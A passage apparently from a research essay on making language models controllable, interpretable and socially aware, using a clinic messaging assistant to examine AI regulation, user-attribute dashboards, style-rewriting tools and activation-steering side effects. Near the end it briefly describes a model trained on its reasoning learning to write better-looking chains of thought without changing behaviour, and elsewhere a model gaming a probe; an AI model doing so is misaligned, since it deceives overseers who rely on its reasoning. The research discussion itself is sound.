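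The premise doesn't hold for conditions that mean the same thing to every reader, such as the date of an operation. Even for warmth, the social awareness can come from staff who know their patients. They can replace "be warm" with "apologise once, use the surname and offer another date", which a model can follow without social awareness of its own. The model needs that awareness only when the assistant writes to more kinds of reader than the staff can write instructions for.

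### Whether social awareness needs control

Models sometimes fail to act on social facts. For example, Das and Srihari's chatbot barely improved after getting the right rule of thumb. If the clinic's assistant represents that Ms Hughes has no medical training but still writes "arthroplasty", a readability check can reject the draft.

But this is a weakness of particular models. A tactful receptionist acts on what she notices without anyone telling her how formal to be, and a better model might do the same. Yang and colleagues argue that social awareness must meet four requirements, none of which is control by a deployer. The table applies each requirement to the clinic's assistant.

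| Requirement | Example for the clinic |
|---|---|
| Socially diverse data, with representations that move from categories to individuals | It replaces a guess based on a patient's age with what she has actually written |
| Reach into interaction, different cultures and media other than text | It can handle a phone call as well as a single message |
| Adaptability to the context and during the interaction | It drops the cheerful tone when a patient mentions a bereavement |
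| Interpretable or explainable use of social awareness in reasoning | It can show staff that it used short sentences because she asked for them |

Adaptability comes closest to control, but here the system does the adapting, and it could adapt in ways the clinic doesn't want.

Conflicts between norms are a better reason to accept the premise. A model may fully capture both a son's wish to shield his father from a test result and the father's right to see it. Someone still has to decide which norm the clinic follows, and the model has to keep to that decision. This would be true even if the model applied everything it had learned.

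### Whether both need interpretability

Yang and colleagues make explainable reasoning a requirement for social awareness, so interpretability is part of social awareness by definition. That definition alone gives a doubter no reason to accept the requirement. Their remarks on stereotypes as starting points suggest a better argument.

Suppose 60 per cent of patients over 70 prefer plain wording, and the assistant starts from that figure when it writes to a new patient of 75. She replies and uses the term "arthroscopic debridement". If 2 per cent of the patients who prefer plain wording would use such a term, and 20 per cent of the others would, the chance that she prefers plain wording falls to

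$$\frac{0.6\times0.02}{0.6\times0.02+0.4\times0.2}\approx0.13$$

An assistant that updates in this way starts with a stereotype and ends with something closer to a description of her. Another assistant might ignore her reply and keep writing for the average 75-year-old. If a patient does prefer plain wording, both assistants could send the same message, and the staff couldn't tell from it which kind they had. But the assistant that relies on age would choose the wrong style for two in five patients in that group.

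The case that control needs interpretability is weaker. If every message passes the reading-level check and contains the right date, the clinic may not care how the model chose the words. It should care if the model makes messages plainer by leaving out the instruction not to eat before surgery, but it could find that omission by checking for the instruction, without knowing why the model left it out.

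### What the law requires

A deployer can be responsible for all three goals without the goals depending on one another, just as a clinic is responsible for both its car park and its operating theatre. But if the law required all three goals, deployers would have a practical reason to plan for them together.

The European Union amended its AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July. It postponed duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, until December 2027 or August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations against reading the regulation as a broad pause.

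The Act uses "deployer" more narrowly than engineers often do. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes "providers" as the developers of AI systems and "deployers" as their users. A clinic that buys a finished assistant is a deployer. If the clinic builds its own assistant on a rented model and runs it under the clinic's name, it may count as the assistant's provider and have more duties. Buying from an American company wouldn't avoid the Act, because the amended text that Osborne Clarke (2026) published covers any provider that places systems on the EU market, wherever that provider is based.

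An assistant that only announces appointment changes is probably not high-risk, but one that also decides which patients need emergency care might be, since the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. The 2024 text requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Good documentation could meet much of this requirement even if nobody knows what in the model produced a particular message. Deployers must also assign competent people to oversee the system, which is different from being able to set its tone.

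Even for ordinary systems, Article 50 requires providers to design them so that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. The law firm Cobalt points out that the article's transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026 despite the delay for high-risk systems.

The Act comes closest to requiring social awareness in its ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that pressed a frail patient into an unsafe early discharge could break this rule, but a merely tactless one would not. The Omnibus may also make it easier to test for unfairness. A clinic may need data on ethnic origin, which European data protection law restricts, to find out whether patients of Vietnamese origin get vaguer messages. Orrick reports that the amendments extend the legal basis for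 some data processing that detects bias.

China's new rules require more social awareness but apply to fewer systems. Five government agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the rules cover public services that imitate a person's character, thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists their main demands as content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction, and stronger protection for minors and elderly users. Article 13, as summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, also requires providers to identify risks to users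 promptly and respond, so providers need some way of noticing that a user is in trouble. None of these demands requires providers to explain why the model wrote a particular reply.

Latham & Watkins note that the rules exclude services without ongoing emotional interaction, such as automated customer service. An assistant that reschedules operations would therefore fall outside them, but one that chatted every evening with patients recovering alone might not. In the Chinese legal article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the definitions and say the rules leave it unclear who is regulated. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and want mental condition to be considered when deciding which users are vulnerable.

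Neither set of rules makes deployers responsible for controllability, interpretability and social awareness as such. The fourth premise is more convincing as a description of practice, because a patient who gets a cold, confusing or unfair message will complain to the clinic rather than to the model's developer.

### A dashboard that shows what the model infers

Some researchers have tried to combine the three goals in one system. For *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel that shows what the model infers about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The user can correct an inference, for example by setting "male" to 100 or 0 per cent, and have the model answer again.

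It runs on Llama-2-13B. The researchers had no suitable conversations labelled with these attributes, so they had two language models role-play 13,900 of them. The program reads an attribute by adding a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation and applying a linear probe to the activation at the last token. It changes the inference by steering the activations at ten layers while the model generates its reply.

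A probe's weights can serve as the steering vector, but Chen and colleagues got better steering from separate "control probes". They trained these on the activation at the end of the user's message, where the model is about to answer the request. To compare the two kinds of probe, they asked 30 questions per attribute and had the model answer each one under opposite settings, such as male and female. GPT-4 then matched the answers to the settings. The table gives the results as percentages.

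| Attribute | Reading probe: accuracy | Reading probe: steering success | Control probe: accuracy | Control probe: steering success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98 | 90 | 96 | 100 |
| Gender | 94 | 80 | 91 | 93 |
| Education | 96 | 87 | 93 | 100 |
| Socioeconomic status | 97 | 93 | 95 | 97 |

The steering sometimes changed the model's factual claims. When a user asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested direct and connecting flights. With the user's status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

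Nineteen people then used the dashboard to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, its readings for age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time, well below the accuracy on role-played conversations. Averaged over all turns, they were right 70.4 per cent of the time for men and 58.6 per cent for women. Nearly half of the participants found biased answers. One asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, set his status towards low, and got an eight-day plan. The researchers had not expected this kind of bias. The sample was small and highly educated, with nine people holding doctorates, so it gives little evidence of how typical patients would react.

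Of the three goals, TalkTuner best serves interpretability. Its readings could accurately show what the model had inferred about a user even when the inference was wrong, as when it showed a man as female while the chatbot was suggesting dresses to him. Someone investigating a bad answer needs to see that inference. The steering adds weak evidence that the inferred attribute affects the model's ordinary answers.

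The control is narrower because it lets users change only how the model represents them, not how plain or warm the text is. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, so the control worked, but she should not have needed it to get those answers.

Of the three goals, TalkTuner does least for social awareness. It covers only the receiver, one of Hovy and Yang's seven social factors, and sorts people into a few categories instead of treating them as individuals. The researchers removed a non-binary category because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. Their test of steering also rewards stereotyped answers to some extent, because GPT-4 could reliably match answers to genders only if the answers for men and women differed recognisably. A model that gave everyone the same sensible advice would have failed the test.

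### A disguise with named settings

Suppose a patient wants to complain about her clinic anonymously, but the staff know how she writes. *StyleRemix* (Fisher, Hallinan and colleagues, 2024), which became a chapter in the control part of Fisher's dissertation, describes a tool designed for this sort of problem. The tool rewrites a text along seven style axes: length, use of function words (such as "if" and "would"), grade level, formality, sarcasm, voice, and type of writing.

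The researchers first had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite 1,500 paragraphs in 16 directions, such as more formal and less formal. For each direction they trained an adapter, a small set of added parameters, for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. To disguise an author, the program measures her writing on the seven axes and subtracts the average of $m$ authors in the same genre:

$$\bar{x}_i=x_i-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}x_j$$

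The program picks the axes on which the patient differs most from the average and moves the text towards the average. Each adapter's weight depends on the size of the difference. The weight is 0.7 for differences of up to one standard deviation, 0.9 up to two, 1.2 up to three and 1.5 beyond that. If the patient's writing is 2.4 standard deviations less formal than average and her sentences are 1.3 standard deviations shorter, the program combines the "more formal" adapter at 1.2 with the "longer" adapter at 0.9.

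The main measure is the drop rate, which is how much rewriting reduces a classifier's accuracy in naming the author, as a proportion of its original accuracy. A fall from 94 to 55 per cent accuracy is a drop rate of about 41 per cent. The overall score multiplies the drop rate by scores for grammar and keeping the content. In each cell below, the first number is for the version of StyleRemix with the best overall score in that genre. The second is for Llama-3-70B, a much larger model that the researchers simply told to rewrite the text.

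| Genre | Drop rate | Grammar | Content kept | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential speeches | 41.2 / 16.8 | 66.5 / 70.2 | 77.3 / 80.2 | 21.2 / 9.5 |
| Novels | 35.6 / 11.3 | 63.5 / 75.4 | 72.9 / 81.5 | 16.5 / 6.9 |
| Scholarly texts | 11.5 / 2.5 | 44.7 / 66.6 | 68.8 / 84.0 | 3.5 / 1.4 |
| Blogs | 42.0 / 18.9 | 65.3 / 74.0 | 74.2 / 77.8 | 20.4 / 10.9 |

StyleRemix disguises authors better than the larger model, but with a drop rate of 41 per cent, a classifier that was originally right 94 per cent of the time is still right more than half the time. The patient might not want to rely on StyleRemix. Its lead was much smaller in a human evaluation of 20 texts per author, where it scored 69.9 per cent overall against 66.3 for the next best method.

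StyleRemix mainly serves control, since the user can choose the axes and how hard to push on each. It serves interpretability only in part, because the weights accurately record what the user or the program set but don't show why the network produced a particular word. One version applies the adapters one after another, so the user can see the text after each change. This is easier to follow, but in all four genres it scored lower overall than merging the adapters.

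The tool has a social purpose, but its method does not account for the reader. One blogger wrote casually about a teacher on crutches. The disguised version reads "Mr. Curphey, significantly, is navigating our classroom utilizing crutches", which would puzzle the blogger's friends. Disguising a speech made its tone more sarcastic, and a sarcastic complaint might not persuade a clinic.

### From probe readings to preference data

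StyleRemix and TalkTuner both act while the model is writing. Wang's 2026 Columbia University dissertation, *Aligning Words With More Human Worlds*, aims to use similar information in training. In the proposed method, Lamarckian Preference Tuning, probes first locate passages with faults such as vagueness, wordiness or unsupported claims. The model then rewrites those passages, and the original and improved texts become pairs for preference training. The method is named after Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. The dissertation's abstract gives no results for the combined method, but two of Wang's earlier papers test parts of it separately.

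In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes on Llama-2-13B to detect hallucinations, statements that the source text does not support. If an assistant wrote "14 June" when the clinic's records had 14 May, such a probe should flag the date. The probes worked well on text like their training data, and beat an expert annotator at identifying responses that contained a hallucination. But they generalised poorly between tasks, so a probe trained on news summaries might miss errors in appointment messages.

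The 2025 paper on text spans tests the rewriting and training, using people instead of probes to find the faults. Annotators marked passages they liked or disliked in a model's answers and gave reasons. The model then corrected one disliked passage at a time. If a patient marked "deferred" as confusing and "should this cause any inconvenience" as cold, the model would revise the message twice. Each version forms a training pair with the next, so this message would yield two pairs.

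The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in several ways on 277 annotated answers containing 1,303 disliked passages. Four people and a GPT-4-based judge compared the resulting models, and the researchers used these comparisons to calculate Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

| Training pairs | Elo, people | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 | 1355 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | 1465 | 1376 |
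| Original and first correction | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Every step of the rewrite | 1634 | 1629 |

Human judges put stepwise rewriting 169 points ahead of ordinary preferences, which corresponds to winning about 73 per cent of comparisons. The size of this lead is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 4 to 247 points. The model judge's results support the same conclusion more strongly. Marking passages took only 9 per cent longer than choosing between answers. The difference between full and stepwise rewriting was not statistically significant, so most of the gain came from rewriting itself.

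CH-Wang and colleagues say they had not yet tried having the model supply the feedback, so their results don't show that replacing people with probes would work. A model trained on a probe's readings might also learn to score well on the probe without improving the text.

The combined method would help with control by changing what the model tends to write, though a clinic couldn't adjust the effect from one message to the next. The probes would make the training signal easier to inspect by showing the developer which passage each correction was for, but the trained model would be no easier to interpret.

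Other parts of the dissertation give social awareness a lot of attention, comparing Chinese and American norms and drawing on interviews with deaf and hard-of-hearing people about music captions. But most of the faults it names for the probes to detect are not social. A probe for vagueness might not distinguish a carelessly vague message from one that deliberately leaves out the surgeon's illness.

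### Whether behavioural tests are enough

A serious objection to the premise about interpretability is that staff can learn a great deal by changing the input, such as swapping names or rewording questions in dialect, and comparing the outputs. Yang and colleagues themselves suggest testing models against what psychology and behavioural economics predict about people's trust and attitudes to risk. None of this involves looking at activations, and if the assistant treats everyone well in every relevant test, the clinic may not need an explanation.

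Whether this is enough depends on how many features could affect the wording. Suppose a patient's record and messages contain 20 of them, including her name, postcode and spelling, and that each has two versions. Testing them one at a time with 200 messages per version takes 8,000 messages. Testing every pair, to catch features that matter only in combination, takes 190 sets of four versions, or 152,000 messages. There are more than a million possible combinations of all 20.

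TalkTuner suggests how examining a model's internal representations can help reveal bias. A postcode, a job and a spelling mistake might all lead a model to infer low socioeconomic status, and changing that inference inside the model tests the effect they share. A participant found the shortened holiday this way. But someone still had to compare the two itineraries, so the method supplements behavioural testing rather than replacing it. The researchers also chose the four attributes in advance, so their probes could not have revealed a bias that depended on something else.

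Behavioural tests are probably enough for an assistant that sends a few kinds of appointment message, and a clinic that rents its model has little alternative to them. Interpretability becomes more valuable as the assistant's tasks and readers become harder to list.

### Tools that need only control

Some tools seem to need only one of the goals. A program that inserts the new date from the clinic's records has to be reliable but doesn't need social awareness. StyleRemix is a less obvious case. It has no social awareness of its own, but the patient can supply it if she chooses the style axes herself, reads the complaint before sending it and removes the sarcasm.

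A good message to a patient may require control, some knowledge of the reader and a way to find out what went wrong, but the model doesn't have to provide all three, which limits the argument considerably. Staff who review each message can supply what is missing. If an assistant sends thousands of messages without review, the clinic has to rely more on the model, or on checks it has built around the model.

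### Choices inside a joint goal

Combining the goals can also hide a trade-off between them, as StyleRemix's overall score shows. On scholarly texts, its best version scores 3.5 and Llama-3-70B only 1.4, but StyleRemix's grammar score is 22 points lower. Because the overall score multiplies the separate scores, a better disguise can make up for worse grammar, which a scholar who has to submit the text might not accept.

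A single score for "controllable, interpretable and socially aware" text would let gains offset losses, even though the two could fall on different people. Chen and colleagues mention a possible tension between giving users the biases they want and giving answers that serve society as a whole. An anxious patient may want the assistant to play down the risks of surgery, while the clinic needs her to understand them before she consents. The clinic could count a reassuring answer as a success for social awareness because it suits her feelings, or as a failure because it harms her interests. An average would not show which the clinic had chosen.

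Keeping the scores separate and setting a minimum for each shows the trade-off between them. If a scholar required a grammar score of at least 60, both versions of StyleRemix that merge adapters would fail on scholarly texts. The version that applies adapters one after another would pass with 65.8, but its drop rate is only 1.8 per cent, so the scholar would have to choose between good grammar and effectively disguising the author.

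## What control costs, and whether understanding a model helps to control it

StyleRemix disguised scholarly texts better when it also damaged their grammar, and other control methods involve similar trade-offs. Stronger control usually does more damage. If a clinic makes its messages warmer, they may become vague or no longer answer the patient's question.

### Why stronger control makes text worse

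Guided decoding multiplies each word's probability by its score raised to the power of the control strength $s$. Suppose a message begins "We are". The model gives "sorry" a probability of 0.3 and "hugging" 0.003, while a classifier puts the chance of a warm message at 0.8 after "sorry" and 0.96 after "hugging". The probability of "hugging" relative to "sorry" is then

$$\frac{0.003}{0.3}\times\left(\frac{0.96}{0.8}\right)^{s}=0.01\times1.2^{s}$$

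At strength 1, "sorry" is still about 83 times as likely as "hugging", but at strength 30, "hugging" is more than twice as likely as "sorry". The model gave "hugging" a low probability because clinics don't write this way, and strong control overrides this. Higher strength also magnifies the classifier's mistakes. If it overrates a word by 20 per cent, the word's relative probability is 1.2 times what it should be at strength 1 and about 6 times what it should be at strength 10. Preference training with a small $\beta$ has the same weakness, because it also lets the score outweigh the original model.

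Activation steering causes damage in a different way. In the earlier example, the steering vector was $v=(2,0)$, and adding $0.5v$ raised the first number of an activation from 0.5 to 1.5. Adding $5v$ would raise it to 10.5, far above the average of 3 for warm answers. The later layers learned to process activations from ordinary text and were not trained on activations like this one, so the output may become repetitive or incoherent.

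The relative size of a steering vector depends on how long activations typically are at the layer where it is added. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of an activation. If activations are typically 50 units long, adding a 10-unit vector is a 20 per cent change. In a layer where they are typically 10 units long, the same vector is as long as the activation. A steering strength that worked in one model may be far too high in another.

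Even a moderate push can have side effects, because directions for different properties overlap. If the directions for warmth and chattiness have a cosine of 0.3, adding 10 units of warmth also adds 3 units of chattiness.

### What steering does to the rest of the text

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* found that steering Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours made its replies much less relevant and coherent. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100. Steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that were only given a prompt. They averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for the prompted models. The steered model often displayed the target behaviour instead of answering the question.

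One of the prompted models was a GPT-4 model, which is more capable than Llama, but even the lower of the two prompting scores is nearly 35 points above the steering score. The averages may still exaggerate the damage, because they cover all the strengths the study tried, from 1 to 20. Most traits peaked at low or moderate strengths, so a careful developer would not use the highest settings.

Tuning can limit the damage but probably can't remove it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, varied the strength of each steering method they tested. With every method, stronger steering made the replies less relevant to the instruction.

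The most systematic study of side effects is *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* by Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026). They listed 67 behaviours, such as concision, thoroughness and refusal. In each of three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, they found steering vectors that worked for 47 to 52 of these behaviours. They tried each vector at five strengths within the range where the text stayed coherent, and another model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. If thoroughness falls from 3.0 to 2.6 as the concision vector goes from one end of its range to the other, the side effect on thoroughness is −0.4.

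Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, so steering towards one behaviour changed about 22 to 33 others. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects came from the particular steering directions and not simply from disturbing the model.

Initiative, depth of explanation and step-by-step help rose together while concision fell, or the reverse, and this single pattern explained about 64 per cent of the variance. Reply length accounted for at most 19 per cent of the effects. If warmth follows this pattern too, a clinic that steers its model towards warmth will get more explanation and offers of help, which a patient who only needs a date may not want. Steering can also weaken a model's safety training, even when the intended change is harmless.

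Developers would like to predict side effects before they steer, and they usually check the cosine between two steering vectors. Ong and colleagues found that the plain cosine explained at most 19 per cent of the variance in side effects, and its best refinement 23 per cent. One reason is that the cosine is symmetric, while side effects often are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs. For these pairs, no symmetric measure can predict both effects correctly.

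Raj reached a similar conclusion with seven behaviours in four models. The cosine correlated weakly with the signed side effect (0.29) and almost not at all with the side effect's size (0.04).

### Effect and damage on one scale

A stronger method is only better if its side effects don't grow too much. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* therefore compared 23 methods by plotting control against damage at every strength. No steering method beat prompting without doing more damage. The damage score is the average loss on eleven measures, which cover qualities such as fluency, knowledge, mathematics and bias.

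The strongest alternative to prompting was A-PSR, a version of the method from *Steer Like the LLM* that adjusts the steering strength at each token. On a scale from 0 to 2, it raised expression of the target by 1.20 points in Gemma-2-2B and 1.30 in Gemma-2-9B, more than prompting did. The average losses, on measures rescaled to a common range, were 0.11 and 0.12. These averages weight every measure equally, but a clinic may not care whether its assistant gets worse at mathematics. Steering methods did less damage than prompting on some measures, so a clinic that chose its own weights could reach a different conclusion.

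A clinic whose patients speak several languages would care more about how well the methods work outside English. The researchers set each method's strength using English prompts, then tested the methods on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. The table shows four methods' gains and losses for Gemma-2-2B, measured on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in target, English | Gain in target, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
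|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The intended effect was almost unchanged in the other languages, but the damage was greater. A clinic that checked only whether its Spanish messages were as warm as its English ones would miss the added damage. Prompted text also became less relevant in the other languages, but its initial loss of relevance was much smaller.

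### Steering within a fixed limit

A deployer can also decide in advance how much loss of ability it will accept and steer only as far as that allows. Raj tested this approach with difference-of-means vectors on four models of seven to eight billion parameters. For each behaviour, the program picks the strength $\alpha$ that gives the largest gain $G(\alpha)$ within the limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\alpha}\;G(\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_k L_k(\alpha)\ge-\varepsilon$$

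$L_k(\alpha)$ is a cautious estimate (the lower confidence bound) of the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$. The three benchmarks cover academic knowledge, science questions and common sense. The 56 cases covered attempts to increase and to decrease each of seven behaviours. Raj then tested the chosen strengths on new questions, where a setting passed only if it still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit.

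| Accepted loss of accuracy | Cases with any steering | Passed on new questions | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

With a limit of 1 point, not steering at all was the best choice in 32 of the 56 cases. Most failures came from lost accuracy, while the behavioural effect was stable. Over all the settings chosen, steering moved the probability of the answer that showed the behaviour by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the first set of questions and 12.4 on the new ones.

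Raj acknowledges that the result at 1 point partly reflects the cautious estimate. Suppose steering changes whether the answer is right on 8 per cent of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. Average accuracy stays the same, but the standard error is about 0.7 points, so the lower bound is more than a point below zero and the setting fails. The results at 3 and 5 points are better evidence of how strongly the models could be steered without losing much accuracy.

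A limit protects only the abilities that the developer measures. At the 3-point limit, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points on a set of school mathematics problems that the limit did not cover. With only 64 problems, the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. A clinic would have to include its own requirements in the limit, such as stating the correct date and the fasting instructions.

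Multiple-choice results also carried over unevenly to free text. On a judge's scale of 0 to 4, sycophancy averaged 1.35 when Raj steered against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when he steered towards it. Steering in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. A clinic that used a multiple-choice test to choose a vector against made-up facts could therefore get more of them in its messages.

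### Looking for the least damaging change

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to reduce the damage instead of limiting the strength. Their method, COAST, fixes the effect and then searches for the activation that achieves it with the least disturbance. It scales the original activation $h$ and the target direction $d$ to length 1 and looks for a new activation $x$:

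$$\min_x\;(x-h)^\top\Sigma\,(x-h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x\|=1,\;\;d^\top x=\alpha$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the required cosine between the new activation and the target direction. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average of $hh^\top$ over activations $h$ from ordinary text. It penalizes changes more in directions where those activations tend to be large.

If the first number in the activation $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ stands for warmth and the clinic wants to raise it to 0.6, the other two must shrink to keep the length at 1. A change in the second number might count four times as much as an equal change in the third if ordinary text relies more on the second. An existing method called Slerp shrinks both by a fifth, to 0.48 and 0.64, which gives a disturbance of $4\times0.12^2+0.16^2\approx0.083$. The best choice under COAST's formula is about 0.55 and 0.58, with a disturbance of 0.058. Both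 figures leave out the change in warmth, which is the same for the two methods.

Nguyen and colleagues report that in Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between disturbance and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. But this comparison mixes weak and strong steering, and stronger steering both raises disturbance and lowers accuracy. The correlation could therefore be strong even if the weighting by $\Sigma$ made no difference.

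The other evidence is a direct comparison with other steering methods. For the same effect, models were up to 20 per cent more accurate with COAST than with plain vector addition. COAST did about as well as Slerp. Averaged over a range of strengths in four models, its success rate on the target behaviour was between 0.7 points lower and 2.1 points higher than Slerp's, and its accuracy was between 0.25 points lower and 0.33 points higher. Both methods keep the activation's length fixed, so most of the improvement over plain addition probably comes from that and not from COAST's weighting.

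COAST slows the model by only 0.9 to 4 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on one kind of behaviour and did not compare it with prompting, so it improves on plain steering but is not yet a reason to prefer steering to a prompt. A clinic that runs its own model could compute $\Sigma$ from its past letters, which would increase the penalty for disturbing whatever those letters rely on.

### Whether reading a model helps to control it

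Steering changes a model's internal calculations, so its results are evidence about the broader claim that understanding how a model works helps people control it. *Mechanistic Control of Language Models* (Li, 2025), a Harvard doctoral dissertation, defends this claim with four case studies. They examine a model's internal picture of a situation, its stored knowledge, the fading of its attention over time, and its representation of the user. The resulting methods edited the picture, reduced hallucination, kept the system prompt effective in long conversations, and improved planning in dialogue. Keeping the system prompt effective would help a clinic whose assistant gradually stops following an instruction to write short sentences.

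Researchers have since turned this claim into something like a standard procedure. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) surveys research that finds the part of a model behind a behaviour, intervenes on it, and uses the result to improve alignment, capability or efficiency. Such cases are good evidence that understanding a model can lead to control. To find out whether these interventions control a model better than a prompt does, researchers have to test both on the same task.

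On some tasks, steering does hold up. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* also scored how strongly the replies showed the target trait:

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

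The study suggests that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but cannot supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. A clinic might expect steering to work well for warmth, which is more like a personality trait, but these scores don't measure relevance, on which steering did much worse. Successful steering is also little evidence of understanding, because a developer can build a difference-of-means vector from two sets of examples without explaining how the model produces the trait.

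*AxBench* is a more direct test because it measures reading and control separately. It took 500 concepts from a published list of labels for sparse-autoencoder directions in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the detection test, each method had to recognise text containing a given concept. The score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher rating than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the steering test, each method had to bring the concept into replies to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The table gives averages over both Gemma models.

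| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a few added parameters (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained to detect and steer together) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

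In these models, detecting a concept accurately was not enough to control it. The probe was almost the best method in the table at detection but the worst at steering. Choosing the autoencoder's direction by how well it detected the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

Suppose, for example, that the first number in an activation is warmth plus length, and the second is length alone. A probe with weights $(1,-1)$ subtracts length and measures warmth perfectly. But adding $(1,-1)$ to the activation lowers length by one unit and raises warmth by two, so the text becomes shorter as well as warmer. The direction that changes only warmth is $(1,0)$, but a probe with those weights measures warmth badly because it also picks up length. The same problem arose in TalkTuner, which uses separately trained probes for control.

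Prompting also improved much more with a larger model than ReFT-r1 did. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at the earlier of the two layers tested, close to prompting's 0.698. In the 9-billion-parameter model, ReFT-r1 scored at most 0.630, while prompting scored above 1.07.

The result for sparse autoencoders depends partly on how their directions were labeled. A language model wrote the labels, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tended to describe single words and miss broader ideas. If a direction's label is wrong, steering with that direction will fail no matter how strongly it affects the text.

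Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by relabelling the directions with topic tags, such as "baseball", that writers give their posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They measured how often each direction was active in each post and matched it to the closest tag. They then dropped directions with little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these directions steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. When they tried 100 random directions with the original labels, the scores were about as poor as *AxBench* had reported, so the improvement came from choosing and labelling the directions differently.

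Jørgensen and Hansen also found that filtering directions by their effect on the output made little difference. Matching directions to text was mostly enough to find ones that could steer the model, which supports the claim that understanding a model helps to control it. But their method keeps whichever 50 topics match best, while a clinic has to control the attribute it needs, such as warmth, whether or not a good direction for it exists. Topics are also easier to tag than tone. Prompting still worked better than steering, which they call a form of "controlled damage" that is less useful in a product than in research.

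A-PSR may be the best evidence that understanding a model helps to control it. The method came from studying how a prompt changes activations, and it now beats prompting on the *AxBench* score. Wu and colleagues' finding that prompting outperforms every steering method therefore no longer holds on that measure, though it still holds for these models if the broader side effects are counted.

Understanding a model can also help developers who control it by other means. Ong and colleagues used only unsteered text to train probes and a model of how changes spread through the layers. They used these to predict whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour, and were right in 68 to 78 per cent of the cases they flagged. The predictions are far from certain, but they could help a developer decide which side effects to test first. A clinic might also discover from the activations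 that its assistant treats patients with certain postcodes as less educated, and then correct this with a sentence in the prompt.

### Training a model on its explanations

Control can also make a model harder to understand. A developer who reads a model's chain of thought may be tempted to reward or penalise the model according to how sensible its reasoning looks. This can teach the model to write better-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour.

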